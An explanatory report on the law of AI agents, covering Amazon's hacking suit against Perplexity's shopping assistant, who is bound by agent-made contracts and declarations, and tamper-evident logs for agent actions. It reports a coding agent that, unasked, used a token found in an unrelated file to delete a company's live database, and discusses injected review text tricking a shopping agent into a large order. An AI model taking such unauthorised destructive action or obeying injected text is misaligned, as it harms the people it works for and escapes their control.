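On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate openly and told it to stop (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Perplexity publicly replied that Amazon was "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon sued on 4 November (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025).

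Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and on a similar California law. Under the CFAA provision at issue, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and obtained information from it, and that this caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order while the case continues. She reasoned that Perplexity entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She considered the question close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had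 obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

The order never took full effect. Judge Chesney delayed it for a week, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, then put it on hold during the appeal.

### Why the court found that the user "accesses" Amazon

Three judges heard the appeal on 11 June. According to a news report on the investor site Stockopedia, one of them, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

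The court ruled for Perplexity on 4 August. Its reasoning in the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* depends on how the Assistant works:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find an item.
2. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for using the page.
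5. The Assistant follows them, and the user's browser sends the next request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers receive pictures of Amazon's pages but, on the record before the court, never contact Amazon's servers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read as a person or an organisation. They held that the Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the "whoever" that accesses Amazon. They also found that sending instructions to the user's browser did not amount to Perplexity using the tool to enter Amazon's computers. They concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

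Amazon had argued that the law should treat the Assistant's actions as Perplexity's, because the Assistant acts by itself and Perplexity's servers direct it. Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which involved a site that combined people's social media contacts. Power Ventures caused messages to be sent through Facebook with its users' consent. It continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the Ninth Circuit held it liable. In the new ruling, the judges replied that the earlier court had only assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook and had focused on whether it had permission.

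Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. It also cited a case about a browser extension that copied data Facebook had already sent to its users. The judges didn't fully accept this comparison either, because the Assistant does more than collect data passively. They therefore based their decision more on whose computer contacts Amazon's than on an analogy.

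The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favour. This also influenced the judges, who worried that on Amazon's reading, shoppers who used the Assistant might become accomplices to a crime. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, although California's law may define access more broadly.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon warned that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. The judges found this harm abstract and weren't sure how far users would hold the Assistant responsible, since they had chosen to use it. Amazon also pointed to security risks, but according to Perplexity, Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce them. Only one risk in the expert's statement involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

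Each company also had a commercial interest in the result. According to the legal information site FindLaw, Perplexity argued that Amazon mainly feared shoppers would see fewer advertisements, which Amazon denied. Amazon had launched its own shopping agents in 2025. These interests help explain the dispute, but they don't settle whether a shop should be able to refuse an agent.

### What about agents that run on a company's servers?

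The ruling covers an agent that works through the user's browser, but many agents run on their provider's computers. Meta's Muse, for example, runs in virtual machines (separate simulated computers) within Meta's own infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf*).

| | Comet's Assistant, as the court described it | An agent that browses from its provider's servers |
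|---|---|---|
| Whose computer contacts the shop? | The user's | The provider's |
| What do the provider's servers do? | Receive screenshots and return instructions | Load the shop's pages and send the clicks and forms |
| Who accesses the shop under the CFAA? | The user, on the facts before the court | Not decided |

A shop would have a stronger argument against the second kind of agent, because the provider's servers contact the shop's directly. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) also identifies the lack of direct contact as part of the court's reasoning. But the provider could answer that its servers are also a tool and the user still decides what to do. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers.

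Even if the provider does access the site, the shop must also show that the access was unauthorized. The court didn't decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the shop has refused. *Power Ventures* helps the shop on that point, because the company in that case lost after ignoring a demand to stop.

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the facts presented so far, and they wrote that they weren't creating general rules for AI agents. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow the ruling.

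### What can a site still do?

The ruling does not require Amazon to allow agents on its site. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and they did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for a tort, a civil wrong such as trespass.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The case continues in the lower court.

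*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling applies only to the facts the judges had before them, so if the systems turned out to work differently, the lower court might have to reconsider who accesses Amazon. The accusation isn't a court finding, however, and Constantin describes the new complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law.

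Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the conditions of use the shopper had agreed to. Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse would use the store, that the agent didn't identify itself and that it appeared to save customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. Later that week, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

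Amazon argues that apps that buy from other businesses should act openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. But an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so a shop that wants agents to identify themselves may have to accept at least some of them.

Contract terms bind the customers who agreed to them, but they don't automatically bind the company that made the agent. Amazon could close the account of a customer who uses a forbidden agent, though it would then lose the customer. To win a case against the maker, Amazon would need to show that the maker had also agreed to the terms, or find another legal ground.

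In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the lawyer Kieran McCarthy welcomes the ruling but warns that Perplexity may still face other claims. In comments on the post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but the supplier passed their requests through its own network addresses to avoid blocks. A court that follows that case might look closely at how much an agent's maker helps users gain access.

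Goldman sees a difficult choice over whether websites should be able to legally enforce their terms on agents. If every website could, people would have to check for permission before ordinary browsing and might break the law by accident. But Amazon had stated its refusal clearly, and sites need some power to exclude hostile traffic. Goldman also points out that if Perplexity isn't the one accessing Amazon, Amazon may be able to sue Perplexity's users instead.

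## Is a signature or declaration made by an agent binding, and on whom?

A contract made through an AI agent usually binds the agent's user. It can't bind the agent, because software isn't a legal person and can't owe anyone money. An agent can also fill in a declaration for someone, but if the form asks that person to certify that they have checked the facts, or to swear that they believe them, the agent can't do the checking or believing for them.

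### Electronic agents in US law

Two US laws deal with contracts made by machines. The first is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for states to enact. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The second is the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. Both laws mainly stop people from rejecting a contract or signature just because it is electronic, and neither replaces ordinary contract law.

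UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to a record, without review by an individual. The official comments call such a program a tool of the person who uses it. They also suggest that courts could read the definition to include future programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically". An AI agent that orders stock overnight appears to fit the definition.

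Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual saw the terms or knew what the agents did. Massachusetts enacted this rule in *Automated transactions; contracts*. According to UETA's comments, the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

Under Section 9, a record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and anyone may prove this with any kind of evidence, including a security check. In one of the comments' examples, a company's computer reorders goods when stock runs low and puts the company's name on the order, which makes the order the company's. E-SIGN also protects contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It doesn't define when that is so, so other law decides.

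A signature also requires intent, since both laws define it as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts in order to sign. According to UETA's comments, someone can use a private key only to gain access, without meaning to sign anything. The digital signatures on agents' web requests are usually used this way.

UETA covers business, commercial and governmental dealings between two or more people, while E-SIGN's definition of a transaction leaves out governmental affairs, so a permit renewal fits UETA more easily. But states can choose whether to adopt UETA's sections on government agencies accepting electronic records. UETA also doesn't cover wills, and it applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically.

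### Undoing a mistake

Suppose a shopkeeper types 1,000 instead of 100 on a supplier's automated order page. Under section 10 of UETA, the shopkeeper can undo the order if the page gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The shopkeeper must also tell the supplier promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The supplier can remove this right by showing the full order on a confirmation screen, but not through its terms of service.

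The right covers only mistakes that an individual personally makes when dealing with the other party's automated system. If a shopkeeper asks for 100 items and their AI agent orders 1,000, the comments treat this as a system error and leave it to the general law of mistake. The shopkeeper may therefore have less protection when an agent enters the wrong number than when a person does. West Virginia's statute, *Effect of change or error*, has the same limit.

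Section 10 could also help users of agents if the two sides have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If only one side follows the procedure, and the other would have found the error by following it, the side that complied can undo the transaction. Suppose the supplier agrees to compare each order with a hash of the one the shopkeeper approved, and then skips the comparison. The shopkeeper would have a good case for cancelling the extra 900 items.

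### Signatures and seals in the European Union

The *European Digital ID Framework* reproduces the definitions in eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and signatures. Under these definitions, only a natural person (a human being) can be a signatory, and only a legal person, such as a company, can create an electronic seal.

A person uses a signature to sign, whereas a seal is evidence that a document came from an organisation and has not been altered, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). An organisation can also seal its software or servers, so a seal does not necessarily express agreement. If a transaction requires a "qualified" seal, the regulation's highest security level, a qualified signature from the organisation's authorised representative should be equally acceptable.

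EU law, as published on EUR-Lex, gives a qualified signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the data is intact and came from the stated source, but not that the data is true. A permit office could let software seal thousands of receipts a day, and each receipt would be presumed to come from the office even if no official had read it.

An AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, so it can't be a signatory or own a seal. It might still operate its user's signing tools, but advanced signatures, and the qualified signatures one level above them, must use signing data that the signatory can keep "under his sole control" with a high level of confidence. The recitals allow another company to look after the signing device if the signatory keeps that control.

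If the agent prepares a lease and the shopkeeper approves the signature on a phone, the shopkeeper probably has sole control. That is much less certain if the agent can sign anything with a stored credential. A signature that fails this test may still carry legal weight, because a court can't reject an electronic signature solely for falling short of the qualified level. But eIDAS leaves the validity of contracts to other EU and national law, so it doesn't determine whether the lease binds the shopkeeper.

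### A model law for automated contracts

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonise trade law, approved its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it. It expressly covers systems that may not give the same output each time, which include most AI agents.

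Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute automated actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The guide suggests asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A shopkeeper can be the user even if an AI company runs the agent on its own servers. An unexpected result alone doesn't prevent attribution.

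Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives the user a way out of some unexpected results. The other side can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- The user could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

A supplier should notice if an agent offers $3,000 for a $3 mug, but has no reason to suspect anything if the agent orders 120 mugs instead of 100, and that order is binding. Article 8 is optional because some of those involved thought existing law could already handle such cases and feared that a new rule would interfere with it.

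### Agreeing, certifying and swearing

The rules above mainly concern contracts. Forms often ask for more than agreement:

| Act | What the signer has to supply | A real rule | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to a contract | Intention to accept, which can come from setting up the agent | Massachusetts's section 14 | Everything, including the final click |
| Certifying a fact | The review or approval that the certificate describes | US drug regulator's rules on electronic records | Collect the evidence and prepare the record |
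| Declaring under penalty of perjury | An honest belief that the statement is true | US income tax return, Form 1040 | Fill in the form |

The US Food and Drug Administration's rules, 21 CFR Part 11, apply to electronic records that drug and medical device companies must keep. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Two people can't share a signature. *The Regulatory Reality of AI and Electronic Signatures* (2026), an article by the software vendor DNXT Solutions, concludes that an AI agent can't sign because the rules require the signer to be a specific individual.

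US securities law is stricter about certain certificates. The chief executive of a listed company must certify that they have reviewed its annual and quarterly reports, and under Rule 13a-14 nobody else may sign this certificate for them under a power of attorney.

On Form 1040, the taxpayer declares under penalties of perjury that they have examined the return and believe it to be true, correct and complete. A taxpayer can let a human preparer enter the PIN that serves as their electronic signature, but must first sign Form 8879, which contains the same declaration about having examined the return. The declaration is therefore still the taxpayer's, even though the preparer enters the PIN. An agent could enter the PIN under the same arrangement.

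Attribution can't replace the taxpayer's part because it determines only whose act the filing was. If the shopkeeper's agent clicks to declare that the shopkeeper has read the form, a court can treat that click as the shopkeeper's. But if the shopkeeper hasn't read the form, the declaration is still false, and it becomes the shopkeeper's own.

That doesn't necessarily make the shopkeeper a criminal. Federal perjury requires a person to willfully declare something they don't believe, and someone who never saw the figures may have had no belief about them. The declaration is meant to ensure that the signer honestly believes the figures, and in that case it would have failed to do so. The same problem exists when people sign forms without reading them, but an agent can sign thousands of forms this way.

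UETA and E-SIGN both allow electronic oaths, but they change only the medium. In an example from UETA's comments, a buyer who wants to send a sworn complaint about defective goods still has to take an oath. A court clerk in the same room administers it, watches the buyer sign electronically and adds the clerk's own electronic signature. E-SIGN also leaves legal requirements in place, except those for paper, writing or ink.

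### Who bears the loss when something goes wrong?

Suppose the shopkeeper tells an agent to order 100 mugs from a supplier's website, and the supplier ships whatever the agent orders. The table gives the probable result under US law.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss | Main rule | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders 100 mugs, which then don't sell | The shopkeeper | UETA sections 9 and 14 | Whether a language-model agent is an "electronic agent" |
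| The agent misunderstands and orders 1,000 | The shopkeeper, unless the supplier should have noticed or caused the error | The law of mistake | How odd an order must be before the supplier has to ask |
| A stranger's review tricks the agent into ordering 1,000 | The shopkeeper at first, with a better argument for cancelling | Attribution, then mistake or fraud | Whether the order was still the shopkeeper's act |
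| The agent orders after the shopkeeper has withdrawn permission | The shopkeeper if the supplier didn't know, and the supplier if it did | Attribution and notice | Whether rules about human agents apply to software |

US law lets one party escape a contract over its own mistake only in limited circumstances. The mistake must concern something basic and change the deal materially, and the party must not have accepted the risk. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A supplier might have caused the mistake if its tool's name misleads agents, as `finalizeCart` could. But the supplier could answer that the shopkeeper accepted the risk by letting an agent shop unsupervised.

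One of the closest appellate rulings, Singapore's *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), involved older trading programs that exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the trading platform. The platform reversed the trades, but the court held that it had no right to and rejected the argument that the trades were a mistake. The judges determined what the winning side knew from its programmer's state of mind, because the program could only do what the programmer had set it to do. This reasoning is harder to apply to an AI agent, whose developer can't predict each order.

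If injected text misleads the agent, the shopkeeper can argue that the attacker placed the order. UETA's comments allow evidence of fraud or forgery to defeat attribution. But the shopkeeper's own agent placed the order using a valid login, so the usual security evidence points to the shopkeeper. The supplier's position is weaker if the review containing the injected text was on the supplier's own page and the supplier had received earlier complaints.

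Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law covers interference by third parties, but it may not help much here. The user must show that they couldn't reasonably have expected the interference, which gets harder as prompt injection becomes better known. The supplier must also have had reason to know that something was wrong. The model law leaves open any claim the shopkeeper may have against the company that runs the agent.

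If a shop dismisses the employee who places its orders but doesn't tell the suppliers, the former employee's orders can still bind the shop, because the suppliers reasonably believe that the employee still has authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority. If an AI agent is only a tool, the doctrine doesn't directly apply, and the court must ask whether the order was still the shopkeeper's act. The shopkeeper would have a weak case for denying that it was if they had told the agent to stop but left it logged in, and a strong case if they had cancelled its access on the supplier's site.

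Payments have their own rules. If a consumer gives someone a card or password, US federal rules on bank transfers treat that person's transfers as authorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as "someone" under these rules. Either way, the safest way for a user to withdraw an agent's authority is to notify the bank or site as well as the agent.

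### Is existing law enough?

Recent rulings and statutes mostly prevent people from blaming the software. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as its user's tool, though the court was applying anti-hacking law, not contract law. A California statute in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm or whether they could have foreseen it.

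According to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, also declines to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa describes a coding agent at the software company PocketOS that found an access token in an unrelated file and, without being asked, used it to delete the storage volume holding the company's live database. The agent's power to do this depended on how people had stored the token and what they had allowed it to do, so calling the agent "rogue" doesn't explain how it got that power.

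Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the standard US restatement of agency law, thinks that AI agents fit existing legal categories. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) quotes her view that such software is a tool, "and not the common law agent of either" the company that made it or the person using it. Mik agrees, and criticises scholars who assume that software must be a legal agent because its sellers call it one. On this view, the software's ability to work alone makes no legal difference.

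Others see a gap in the law. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, worries that agents with digital wallets can move money without becoming legally responsible for what they do. Précsényi (2026), in *Asserting the rule of law in tomorrow's agentic world*, argues that agents behave somewhat like legal persons but have no legal capacity, and that the law lacks a "digital power of attorney". *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, June 2026) describes the question of who pays when an agent harms consumers as wide open.

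DeMott's view of whom an ordinary purchase binds is convincing. Treating the agent as a legal person would add a defendant with no money. Hoppe's worry is most serious when nobody can identify the wallet's owner, but that problem calls more for evidence of who owns it than for a new legal category. Précsényi's point about delegation is stronger. Even if a supplier accepts that the shopkeeper is responsible for the agent, it may still have no standard way to check what the shopkeeper allowed the agent to buy.

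Software could fill part of this gap. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Riedl, 2025) uses agency law to identify what can go wrong, then looks for solutions in software design. Riedl argues that the usual division between a user's program and a company's server can control an agent differently from, and arguably better than, the way the law disciplines a human agent. For instance, a server can prevent an unwanted order by rejecting a cancelled token, while a court can only decide afterwards who pays for the order.

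Law reformers are working on contracts first. A Commonwealth model law on digital trade is meant to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. In 2025 the European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, May 2026) offers terms for businesses, but it is a working draft that the institute has not approved.

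Businesses can already agree by contract on what counts as approval, how a user withdraws it and who pays for an agent's error, but a contract can't excuse a taxpayer from examining a return.

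## What record shows who did what?

Usually no single record shows who did what. The site operator has a record of what arrived and how the site responded, while the user's instruction is stored with the agent's provider or on the user's own computer. Signatures and public logs can make these records hard to change without anyone noticing, but they can't show that a declaration was true or that the user understood it.

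Suppose the shopkeeper finds a charge for a three-year renewal after asking the agent for one year. Settling the dispute would take six pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Who usually has it | Is it in the office's ordinary log if the agent used the shopkeeper's session? |
|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper's instruction | The shopkeeper or the agent's provider | No |
| The agent and its version | The agent's provider | No, only the browser's name |
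| The exact form submitted | The office | Usually not |
| The approval | Whoever asked the shopkeeper | No |
| The time | Each party, by its own clock | Yes |
| The office's response | The office | Only a status code and a size |

An ordinary web server log, with the account name added, might contain this line about the renewal:

```text
203.0.113.24 - shopkeeper-4471 [05/Dec/2026:10:12:31 +0000]
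  "POST /renewals HTTP/1.1" 200 512
  "https://permits.example/renew" "Mozilla/5.0 (...) Chrome/..."
```

The line would look the same if the shopkeeper had pressed the button. It could also look the same for a one-year renewal as for a three-year one, because the term is in the request body, which web servers don't normally log. The office's database would contain the three-year renewal but not how it came about. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes the same weakness in payment logs, which typically record that a payment happened without linking it to what the user wanted or approved.

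With an MCP call, the office can also log the tool's name, the inputs, and the name and version the client reports, though the version may be the application's, not the model's. With either route, the office can at least store the finished form and any approval with the permit.

### Signed receipts

The office could still alter its stored records before a dispute. It can make that detectable by issuing a signed receipt for each action. With invented values, one might look like this:

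```json
{
  "record": 20418,
  "action": "renew_permit",
  "account": "shopkeeper-4471",
  "agent_version": "ExampleAgent 1.0",
  "form_hash": "HASH-OF-SUBMITTED-FORM",
  "approval_id": "a-81f3",
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:12:31Z",
  "result": "filed",
  "previous_hash": "HASH-OF-RECORD-20417"
}
```

1. The office files the renewal and fills in the record, including a hash of the form it received.
2. It adds the hash of the previous record, which links the records in a chain.
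3. It signs the record and sends a copy to the agent and the shopkeeper.
4. If there is a dispute, anyone with the office's public key can check the signature, hash the form and compare the result with `form_hash`.

If the office later changes record 20417, its hash no longer matches the one in record 20418. Removing a record from the middle of the chain causes the same kind of mismatch. But *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) points out that removing the latest records leaves a shorter chain that still passes every check. The office also holds the signing key, so it could rewrite the whole chain and sign it again, and only someone who had kept an earlier receipt could prove the change.

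### Transparency logs

A transparency log makes it harder to rewrite or remove records unnoticed. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set out a general design, written mainly for statements about software. For the permit renewal, it would work like this:

1. The office signs a statement about the renewal. The statement can contain just a hash if the form is private.
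2. The office sends the statement to a log, preferably one that somebody else runs.
3. The log's operator checks the signature and applies its published rules on what the log accepts.
4. The operator adds the statement to the log and returns a log receipt, a signed proof that the entry is there.
5. The office gives the shopkeeper the statement and the log receipt, which the shopkeeper can check without contacting the log.

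*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the format of the log receipt. The receipt can be based on a Merkle tree. The operator builds this tree by hashing every entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root.

To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The shopkeeper combines the entry's own hash with the first neighbour, then combines each result with the next neighbour up to the top. If the final result matches the root the operator signed, the entry is in the log. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes, because 2<sup>3</sup> = 8.

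A log with *n* entries needs at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* hashes, rounded up. For one million entries:

log<sub>2</sub> 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9, so the proof needs about 20 hashes

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

Sending every entry's hash would take 32 million bytes. Doubling the log's size adds only one hash to the proof.

For an ordinary renewal, a receipt signed by the office may be enough, because the shopkeeper can use it as evidence of what the office said it filed. A log is more useful when strangers rely on the whole collection of records, as with a petition, or when the signer might want to backdate one.

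### How a witness exposes a log with two histories

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log. The shopkeeper would see a one-year renewal and a court would see a three-year one, each with a valid proof. A witness is an independent party that watches for this. The IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft that the IETF hosts but hasn't adopted, describes what a witness does:

1. It fetches the log's latest signed root and checks the signature.
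2. It asks for a consistency proof, a short set of hashes showing that the log it saw last time is the unchanged beginning of the current one.
3. If the proof is valid, it signs the root too.
4. It publishes its signature somewhere the log's operator can't change.

If the witness has seen the version with the three-year renewal, the shopkeeper's proof leads to a different root, which the witness hasn't signed. If the operator signed both roots and they cover the same number of entries, together they prove that the operator kept two histories.

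The witness must be independent, and readers need to get its public key from somewhere other than the log. A witness can't vouch for anything before its first visit because it has no earlier root to compare. *The Agent Record* therefore reserves its highest rating, "witnessed", for roots that a known witness has compared with an earlier one.

One registry already uses the design for a community of more than 600 AI agents, but nobody had independently rebuilt the checking software when the draft appeared in August. Two reviewers of the original software each found a case in which it checked a signature using a key from the file it was examining, so a forger could have supplied both the file and the key.

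### Drafts for agents' actions

Several proposals adapt signed records and logs to AI agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Kühlewind and Birkholz want each party to record its own part, so that it's possible to find out which agent went wrong. They propose four types of record, which cover conversations and approvals, actions, transfers of authority from one agent to another, and changes in permission.

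*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes one record for each important action, such as a payment or a contract. Each record includes the versions of the model and the surrounding software, the scopes in force, and hashes of what the agent received and produced. The company that runs the agent signs the record, and an independent custodian keeps it. A reference to a signed statement of the user's intention is optional, so a complete record could leave out what the user asked for.

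*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) focuses on that missing part. Before the agent starts, the user signs a permission that sets the task's limits and how long it may take, and the permission goes into an append-only log. If the shopkeeper had signed a limit of one year, the log would show that the agent exceeded it.

Many proposals overlap, so a site operator has no agreed format to adopt. The IETF's draft *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) lists seven others that use signed or chained records.

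The specifications by Birkholz and colleagues and by Steele and colleagues went through IETF review and have been on its standards track since June 2026. The drafts about agents are individual submissions, which have no standing as standards and lapse after six months unless renewed. The April version of Emirdag's draft expired on 15 October. On 6 July the IETF declined a request in Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) for a meeting session on auditing agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of their draft in September.

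### Linking one agent's calls across services

If the agent checks a lease at the land registry, files with the permit office and pays through a bank, each keeps its own log. A trace identifier helps an investigator find the entries that belong together. In its July version, MCP settled the names of the fields for this, so that different programs can recognise them. The main one is `traceparent`, which goes in the `_meta` part of a call:

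```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7c1e9a4b2d6f48039be5a1c07d32f684-5b8e21d9c4f0a637-01"
}
```

The long middle part identifies the whole task and stays the same from call to call. The shorter part after it identifies the step that made the call. Two other fields, `tracestate` and `baggage`, hold extra information. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, a trace can start in the user's application and continue through the MCP server to whatever that server calls next.

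This works only if every program passes the identifier on. A click in the shopkeeper's browser session won't include the identifier unless the browser or the page adds it. The identifier is also unsigned, so a program could copy it from another task. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose adding who is acting, for whom and with what permission. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that ensures different organisations' logs can be matched, and noted that an MCP call contains no verifiable reference to the consent behind it.

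### What the records can't prove

Proof that the office received an income figure doesn't show that the figure is correct. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement proves only who produced it.

A record of approval may show that someone unlocked the shopkeeper's phone and approved a form with a particular hash, but it doesn't prove that they read or understood the form. A valid signature may not be the shopkeeper's, because a stolen key works until its owner discovers the theft and revokes the key.

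Toraman distinguishes three further things that a receipt doesn't show: whether a named person approved this exact action before it ran, whether the receiving system succeeded, and whether the intended effect occurred. For example, a payment agent's receipt may record that the agent sent an order to the bank, but the bank's own record is stronger evidence that the money moved.

Missing records are the hardest problem. Numbering records reveals a gap in the middle of the sequence, but not an action that the agent's software never recorded. If the log's operator signs a receipt as soon as it accepts an entry, and the entry never appears in the log, the receipt is evidence of the omission. But an operator can refuse to sign one, and Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't make an unwilling service record what happened. Their design also fails if all the parties collude. Emirdag's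 fails if only the company running the agent and the custodian collude.

The best evidence is a match between records kept by parties with opposing interests. If the office's receipt and the agent provider's log both show a three-year form, but the shopkeeper's signed permission is for one year, the error probably happened before the form reached the office.

### Permanent records and privacy

A log that nobody can edit can conflict with people's rights over their data. EU data protection law lets people demand that an organisation correct inaccurate data about them and, in some cases, erase their data. There are exceptions, such as when another law requires the organisation to keep the data or when it needs the data for a legal claim.

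The usual compromise is to put only a hash in the log and keep the form elsewhere, where the office can delete it. A plain hash may still reveal the permit's term, because there are only three possible terms and someone who knew the rest of the form could hash all three versions and see which one matched. The office can prevent this by adding a long random value to the form before hashing it. If the office later deletes both the form and the random value, the remaining hash is practically useless to outsiders, although a regulator might not accept that as erasure.

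The office corrects an entry by adding a new one that replaces it. The old entry remains, so a reader who finds only that one may be misled. Emirdag's draft lets the signer replace private values with hashes before signing, but leaves erasure requests to whoever runs the log.

Even if a log leaves out the forms, its times and identifiers show how often an agent acts. A trace identifier can also let the permit office and the bank discover that they are serving the same person. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting such identifiers so that only an auditor can read them, or using a different one for each service where nobody needs to match the records. Otsuka and colleagues see a basic conflict between investigators' need to link events and the privacy requirement to keep them apart. They found no current framework that does both.

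### Does the law require a log?

Most existing duties depend on the kind of record, not on whether an agent created it. For example, the US drug regulator's rules on electronic records require a time-stamped audit trail of entries and changes, and changes must not hide earlier information. US securities firms must keep some records for six years and others for three, under a rule that Emirdag cites.

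The EU's AI Act deals with logs more directly. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically, and under Article 19, their providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Neither article requires a transparency log. High-risk uses include credit scoring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. An agent that only fills in its user's permit renewal probably isn't high-risk. The duties don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

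A public office usually has rules for keeping the forms it receives, but those rules don't normally cover a user's conversation with an agent. So a shopkeeper who disputes a three-year renewal that an agent submitted may have to rely on whatever the agent's provider chose to keep.
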